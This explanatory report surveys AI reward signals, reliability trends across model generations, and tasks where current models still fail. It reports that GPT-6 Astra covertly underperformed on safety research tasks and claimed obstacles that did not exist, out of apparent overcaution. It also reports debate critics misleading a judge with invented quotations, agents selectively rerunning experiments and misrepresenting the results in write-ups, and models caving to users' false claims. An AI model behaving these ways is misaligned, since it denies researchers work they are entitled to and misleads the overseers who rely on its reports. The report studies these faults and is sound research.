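The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on. That stability matters more than the gain to a developer who can't measure the peak. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch improved the solver.

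The debate method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and against a weakened judge it often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think the players in a debate will probably fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

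Training the critic to be honest was harder. With access to the right answers, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. All these results come from mathematics, where an argument can expose a definite mistake. On questions of taste or judgment, a persuasive critic may be much harder for a weak judge to resist.

### Learning from written criticism

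A score rates a response but doesn't include the reasons for the rating. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether written criticism helps developers make better use of limited expert time. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing a detailed assessment and a score for each sample.

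During training, a cheaper grader built from the same model as the policy supplied the rewards. The researchers periodically collected assessments of the policy's latest work and used them to update the grader, either by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it. They then measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
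|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned on written assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

For stories, fine-tuning achieved 80% of the improvement from direct training with a twentieth as many expert assessments, and all of it with a third as many. For research plans, a tenth was enough. A grader that learned only from the expert's written criticism did as well as one that also had the expert's scores. When the grader learned only from the scores, with the same number of samples, quality started falling within 200 steps after every update.

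Even with the savings, the smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 assessments, which would take a human expert 500 hours at ten minutes each. The same Claude model was also used to train the grader and measure the results, so the experiment shows only that the policy's stories scored better with that model, not that people would like them more.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | What it measures | Main cost | Typical failure |
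|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Which response a person prefers | People's time for every pair | Approval of errors that raters can't check |
| Reward model | Which response raters would probably prefer | Comparisons to train it, then little | Higher scores for length, layout or tone |
| Verifiable reward | A final answer or test results | Problems with known answers or good tests | Full reward for bad reasoning or code that fits only the tests |
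| Rubric or checklist | Listed criteria | A list for each prompt and a lot of grading | Padded answers that meet easy criteria and contain unlisted errors |
| AI judge | Overall quality, within the judge's knowledge | Computation for every response | Tricks that fool the judge |
| Debate | Whether a solution survives criticism | Slower training and a second role to train | A critic that wins by misleading the judge |
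| Written feedback | An expert's reasons | Thousands of detailed assessments | A grader that copies the expert's blind spots |

Because the signals fail in different ways, developers can combine them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. But none of the signals in the table rewards calibration by default, so developers have to add that separately, for instance by penalizing wrong answers so that abstaining is worthwhile.

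## Have outputs become more reliable from one model generation to the next?

Many of the best-known failures of language models are weaker or absent in newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the 50 effects had largely disappeared, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Tests of factual knowledge also show large gains over the past year, although some new models answer more questions correctly than their predecessors but are no better at declining to answer when they lack the knowledge.

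### Retesting 50 findings

The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Queen and Zou, who work at Stanford University, ran the same set-up on the newer models and expressed each result as a relative effect size:

e = effect in the newer model / effect in the original study

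A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original study, and 0 means it is gone. For each finding, they fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with a model's release date, and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. They call a finding expired if that value is 0.2 or less.

In 2023, for instance, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. If the effect is measured as the share of fake citations, the finding expires when the trend reaches 11%. A finding can therefore expire while the problem is still serious, since about one reference in nine would still be invented.

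| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, inventing names of software packages, falling for jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
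| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own writing, praising what the user likes, picking some "random" numbers too often |

Effects that later disappeared lasted about 16 months after publication on average, but this varied widely. According to UA.News, models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but they continued to describe Black women as resilient more often than other people for over three years. Developers can measure a maths error and train against it, whereas a skewed choice of adjectives is harder to notice and doesn't make any single response wrong.

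### The effects that grew

Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models tend to abandon a correct answer when challenged. But another form of sycophancy has increased, as models now adjust their praise to the user's preferences more than the original study found. One possible reason is that abandoning a right answer lowers a model's score on any test with known answers, while overpraising a poem doesn't and may please the user.

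Newer models may resist the particular challenges used in the original studies but still give in on other subjects or under longer pressure. University College London and UNESCO asked 15 models to assess common misconceptions about climate change, then argued with them over several rounds. Accuracy fell by 30–35%, according to the Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). Most of the changed answers changed after a single objection, "I don't think that's right." Claiming to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic made no difference without an objection. In the SPINE conversations, four leading models from 2026 also gave in on most false premises within 25 turns.

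The growth in self-preference matters because developers use AI judges both to train models and to compare them. A judge that favours its own writing will overrate a model that has learned to write like it. Other faults in AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers, have become less severe. Models' earlier preference for abstracts written by AI has reversed in the fitted trend. These results are compatible, since a model can favour its own writing without favouring AI writing in general, but they show that a judge's bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another.

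The third effect is that newer models favour some numbers more strongly than older ones do when asked to pick a number at random. A fair choice from 1 to 10 would produce each number about a tenth of the time. This could be another result of the loss of variety in post-training.

### What a trend leaves out

A fitted trend can hide large differences between models. Suppose five models are released around the same time. Four no longer have a fault, and the fifth has it as badly as the original model did. Their average e is 0.2, so the finding counts as expired, even though users of the fifth model would see no improvement. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

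The choice of findings also limits the conclusion. Researchers publish faults they observe in the models of their time, so a list of old findings mostly contains faults of older models. Retesting can show that these faults are gone, but it can't reveal faults in newer models that nobody looked for in 2023. The 44% therefore measures how quickly knowledge about models goes out of date, not how many fewer mistakes newer models make.

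Some of the fading might also have causes other than better models. Researchers are more likely to publish and cite an unusually large effect, so repeating the same test tends to give a smaller one. The original prompts may also be in newer models' training data, since widely cited failures attract many articles explaining the right answer. A model that can count the letters in "strawberry" because thousands of web pages discuss that word might not be able to count the letters in other words. Testing models on new questions of the same kind would help show whether they have gained the general skill or only learned the published answers.

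Published research has the opposite problem, because it often describes models that developers have already replaced. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper that reported that students outperform generative AI on some biology questions, but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

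### Invented citations

The clearest improvement is in citations. When Queen and Zou gave the 2023 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invent them. Turner describes the best current models' rate of invented references on this test as at or near zero.

But a reference can exist without supporting the claim attached to it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* covers a test by Fan and colleagues that counts reference errors, where the source doesn't exist, separately from content errors, where the source doesn't support the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference error rate of 38.6% from memory and 7% with web search. Its content error rate was 83.9% from memory and still 29.5% with web search. GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search, had a reference error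 rate of 6.4% and a content error rate of 51.6%. Checking only whether sources exist would therefore miss most of the errors that remained with web search. Both models are older than the ones that rarely invent references, so the newest may do better on content too.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's input included its earlier mistakes.

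### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models answer without searching. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention adds nothing. Overall scores range from −100 to 100.

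Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that created AA-Omniscience, reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. But Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so the change of questions affects models differently, and small differences between scores on the two versions mean little.

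The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not right

The denominator contains wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, but no right answers. A rate of 88% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, not that 88% of all its answers were false. A model can get a very low rate by hardly answering anything. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

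The published figures are enough to work out how often each model is right and wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was right 68% of the time and scored 46, so it must have been wrong 22% of the time.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 series, November 2025 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
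| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't have the right answer, it abstained less often than the earlier GPT-5 model, so its hallucination rate rose. But it also answered more questions correctly, so it gave fewer wrong answers overall. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a random question from the test, though it is more likely to give a false answer to a question that neither model can answer. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 44 on the same version of the test, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5.

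Google's models also became more accurate before they hallucinated less. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate, 88%. The large drop came in September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, which has a rate of 4% on the new version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's 23-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on a broader index of ability to fewer hallucinations.

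The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, did worse on this measure. Its rate of 11% is almost three times Argon's, and it gave more wrong answers, about 5% of the total compared with 2–4% for Argon. Its net score is still higher than Argon's. Argon isn't among the top three, so it scored no more than 46 and answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The change from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 was similar.

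Whether such a trade is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 59 − 5k. Fable scores higher only if k is below about 0.54, that is, if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. This might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but it is very unlikely to be true for someone looking up a drug dose.

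The score of 54 combines a model's knowledge with how well it acknowledges the limits of that knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, which is a fair reading of the model's knowledge. But on these questions, which were chosen to be hard, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it gave a clearly right or wrong answer, compared with 76% for Fable.

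These gains probably don't come from models having seen the questions in advance. Artificial Analysis keeps part of the test private and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and models did no better on the public questions.

A newer or more capable model doesn't automatically abstain more. *Jais 3* reports results in English and Arabic on SimpleQA Verified, another set of factual questions. All six Jais 3 models, whatever their size, mostly abstained when they couldn't give the right answer, while two of the three frontier models in the comparison nearly always guessed. Abstention therefore seems to depend mainly on how developers train a model rather than on its size.

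Developers have started to advertise progress on reliability. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon, released in November 2026, had the company's lowest fabrication rate so far in internal tests of its coding tool.

### What preference leaderboards measure

Another way to compare generations is to ask people which model they prefer. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

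P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 means 76%.

As with reward models, only differences between ratings matter. If every model improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Older models that stay on the site make it possible to track progress. If a new model wins 76% of votes against an old one, current visitors clearly prefer it. But visitors' prompts and tastes change over the years. Because ratings measure approval, a persuasive wrong answer can earn as many points as a right one.

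Style can change these ratings substantially. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a 65.5% preference for lists and similar structure. If that preference held in every vote, it would produce a rating gap of 400 · log10(0.655 / 0.345), or about 111 points. Leaderboards can correct for style by adding length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model as separate terms, so the rating reflects only the preference these terms don't explain. This correction has the same limits as penalising known shortcuts in a reward model.

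Selective submission also raises ratings. It is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with approval as the proxy reward. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and random variation in the votes gives each rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Collecting new votes for the winner removes this error. But if the versions differ in style, the company has also chosen the one that best suits the site's visitors, and new votes won't reveal that.

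In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on the site, but Meta released a different version to the public. Singh and colleagues later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the launch.

Preference rankings and other tests can therefore give different results for the same model. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 led an index of overall ability and came third on AA-Omniscience, but it was seventh on Arena's text leaderboard. Arena has since added a leaderboard for agents. According to Google, it covers more than 4,200 real sessions and ranks models separately on how well they adapt when a user corrects them partway through a task. This comes closer to measuring whether a model is useful for work than votes on single responses do.

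### The newest models and the ones people use

Improvements in the best models reach users slowly and unevenly. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University ran the same test on the free version of ChatGPT in mid-2024, when it used GPT-3.5, and on GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. For each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers, they asked ten times whether the research supported it. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports the results.

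| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Unsupported hypotheses recognised | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The last row makes the small improvement look even smaller. If the researchers counted it the same way as the first row, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported, and a program that always answered yes would have done nearly as well as either model. GPT-5 mini was also a small model by 2025 standards, so the comparison covers a cheap assistant and not the best one available.

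The gap between the best models and actual use is much larger in the scientific literature, where invented references have increased sharply even though the newest models hardly produce them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The rate was about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began climbing in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

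Yin (2026) also found a sharp rise in invented references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references from four collections of papers and preprints. Yin estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, whereas Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 in more than three years of papers. The audits covered different papers and used different methods, so the true number is uncertain, but both show an increase.

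Several things can explain why published errors rise while the newest models improve. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those from early 2026 reflect models in use in 2025. Greater use can also outweigh improvements in the models. If the share of invented references falls to a tenth but people generate twenty times as many references with AI, the number of invented ones doubles. Topaz told *Nature* that the likely cause is wider use of language models, including older ones. The audit also found signs of paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers in bulk, and it doesn't rule out changes in how databases index papers.

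Readers and editors catch few of these errors. The invented references fit the topic, name real researchers and have plausible dates. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, than in other papers.

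When a model improves, users can become more likely to miss its remaining errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking facts once AI is right often enough. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, so 2% of its answers are wrong and unnoticed. If a newer model is wrong only 5% of the time but its users catch four errors in ten, that share rises to 3%.

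## On what work are the best current models still unreliable?

The best current models are still unreliable on long tasks, on work that an expert has to accept, and in research without a fixed target. They also make simple visual mistakes. Several models released in 2026 miscounted the coffee mugs in a photograph, although AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November of that year. One flagship model did worse work on certain requests without telling the user.

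### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

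The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success over repeated tries and close variations of each question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, and a weaker model outside the top five scored 18.6%. Each of the top five gave at least one right answer in every family of variations, so they seldom lacked a skill altogether.

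These rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong in four tries, which excluded questions those models already answered reliably. The rates may also soon be out of date, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months.

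Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on text, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading. But models do well on some visual questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about which or how many objects were near others, compared with 71.3% for people. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

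A model can answer some questions inconsistently and get others wrong every time. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models analyse satellite images, distinguishes these cases by running each of 226 questions three times. The accuracy column here is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Accuracy per try | Right three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
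| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 183 | 28 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 184 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Opus 5.5's errors cluster on particular questions. If they fell at random, it would be right all three times on about 158 questions and wrong all three times on fewer than one. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time on almost the same number of questions. On the rest, a user who compared repeated answers would notice a disagreement on at least 28 of Sonnet's 43 questions, but perhaps only 11 of Sol's 42. The small, cheap models are far less consistent.

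A single consistency score doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time or fails occasionally on all of them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy per attempt would be 62.5% if it failed the other questions every time, but about 91% if it had the same chance of success on every question.

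### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is then

(1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 300-step task 5% of the time. Its chance of success falls to one half when the number of steps reaches about 0.69 divided by the error rate, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A model that is nearly perfect on single questions can therefore fail most long tasks.

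Agents can also find and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share s of its errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e · (1 − s))^n

If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and catches 90% of those errors (s = 90%), it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it catches none. Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so the ability to recognise a bad result matters a great deal in long tasks.

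Real tasks don't follow the simple formula closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If errors arrived at a constant rate, doubling the length would square the chance of success, giving 21% for the longer tasks. The actual rate is probably higher because tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent fails some early but can do others at almost any length. The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Progress is fast. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones.

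How much a small error matters depends on who uses the result. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents using models from the first half of 2026 had to recreate whole programs so that their outputs matched the originals exactly. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Such a program might be a fine starting point for a programmer, but it could not replace the original.

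### Work that has to satisfy an expert

The maintainer of a software project decides whether to merge each proposed change into it. Code can pass every test and still be a poor change to merge. It may duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions, or come with tests too weak to catch a future bug. Suppose a user reports that a sign-up page crashes when a name contains an apostrophe. An agent fixes that page and the tests pass, but it doesn't look for the same bug elsewhere, as a good programmer would, and the profile page still has it.

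*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would accept the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more requirements that an agent must infer from the request and the existing code. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution earns a weighted score on their criteria, but gets zero if it fails any they consider essential.

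| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The scores combine how often a model meets every essential criterion with the share of points it earns on those tasks, so they aren't the share of changes a maintainer would accept. For example, a model that met every essential criterion on 55% of tasks and earned 90% of the points on those would score 49.5%.

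SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind Opus 5.5 on the earlier version and is almost 22 points behind on the new one. Unstated requirements may explain the wider gap, but the model solutions also change 67% more files, so longer tasks could equally be the cause.

The standard may also be higher than the one human programmers usually meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. Cognition's audits often found overlooked cases in those accepted changes, and once a security hole, so some of the human code would probably fail too.

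Models are also unreliable at office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results as Epoch would grade an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. GPT-6 Astra was easily capable of each step in the experiment, but it failed to notice that the result made no sense.

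Newer models still fall short. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

### Research without a fixed target

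Agents do well at research when a program can score their progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have beaten human experts at tuning the training of small language models. Most research also requires someone to decide which idea is worth pursuing, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up.

Kirgis and colleagues tested those decisions by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers they wrote scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

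The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Other AI tools reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the problems human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer and cited it in their final reports. Both runs left more than half the money unspent.

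The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a tiny sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first set-up probably doesn't explain them. Both models are now several months old.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with a more definite target. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

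The models' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. This is the same selection effect as choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good models for a leaderboard. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that they did little or already existed. Most of the statements were true, so a reader would have had to check the experiments to find the problem.

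GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the human paper, but they still fell short of its result. They also had trouble carrying out a known idea, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole difficulty. However, the test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Even with a measurable target, agents seem to rely on known techniques. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran newer agents on such a task without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

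### Less effort without notice

A lack of ability could explain all the failures so far, but in August 2026 OpenAI researchers noticed a different kind in GPT-6 Astra. On safety research, the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November report on the problem at length.

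OpenAI tested models on pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI then removed attempts step by step to see what explained the gap. These figures come from *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

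| Attempts removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the reasoning revealed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap is therefore closely associated with ethical doubt, even when Astra's visible reasoning contained no decision to do less. This association doesn't prove that doubt caused the poor work, because the tasks that raised no doubts may differ in other ways. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's view that the model was overcautious. OpenAI found no sign that Astra had a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it can't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

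Many of the requests involved tasks such as training a model to evade monitoring, where an open refusal might have been reasonable. Silently reducing effort is worse for the user, who may conclude that a method doesn't work when Astra didn't try it properly. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates could be higher, since Astra usually did worse work in the experiment without writing down any such decision.

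### Do failures gather where training gives the least feedback?

Training mainly improves what the reward measures. Test suites rarely check whether code suits the rest of a project, and no automatic check can determine whether a research question is worth another week of work. One would therefore expect the weaknesses that FrontierCode and the research studies found.

Two pieces of evidence on this cause come from measurements made during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with medical rubrics, answers became more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct. OpenAI found that Astra's gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In at least some tests, one of the graders used in that training scored silently withholding help higher than refusing or doing the full job. But rewarding the wrong behaviour is a different fault from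 missing feedback, and OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the gap. A dataset from supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model's weights, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

FrontierCode, Epoch's office tasks and both research studies are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. They tested finished models, and the companies don't publish which rewards they used in training. Work that is hard to grade also tends to be longer and to depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, and either could make it harder for models however they were trained. The same is true of the long arguments in which models give in to mistaken users.

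Feedback does not explain some failures well. Models still miscount the mugs in a photograph, although the count is easy to check. Task difficulty also explains one contrast in OpenAI's figures better than feedback does. Agents did worst at writing code to run finished models, although tests can measure that code's output and speed. They did much better at monitoring training runs, where it is less obvious what counts as a good job.

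Feedback may matter more for how long a failure lasts. Developers can train against counting errors in photographs as soon as they notice them, but an expert may need days to recognise that an agent gave up on a good idea too early.
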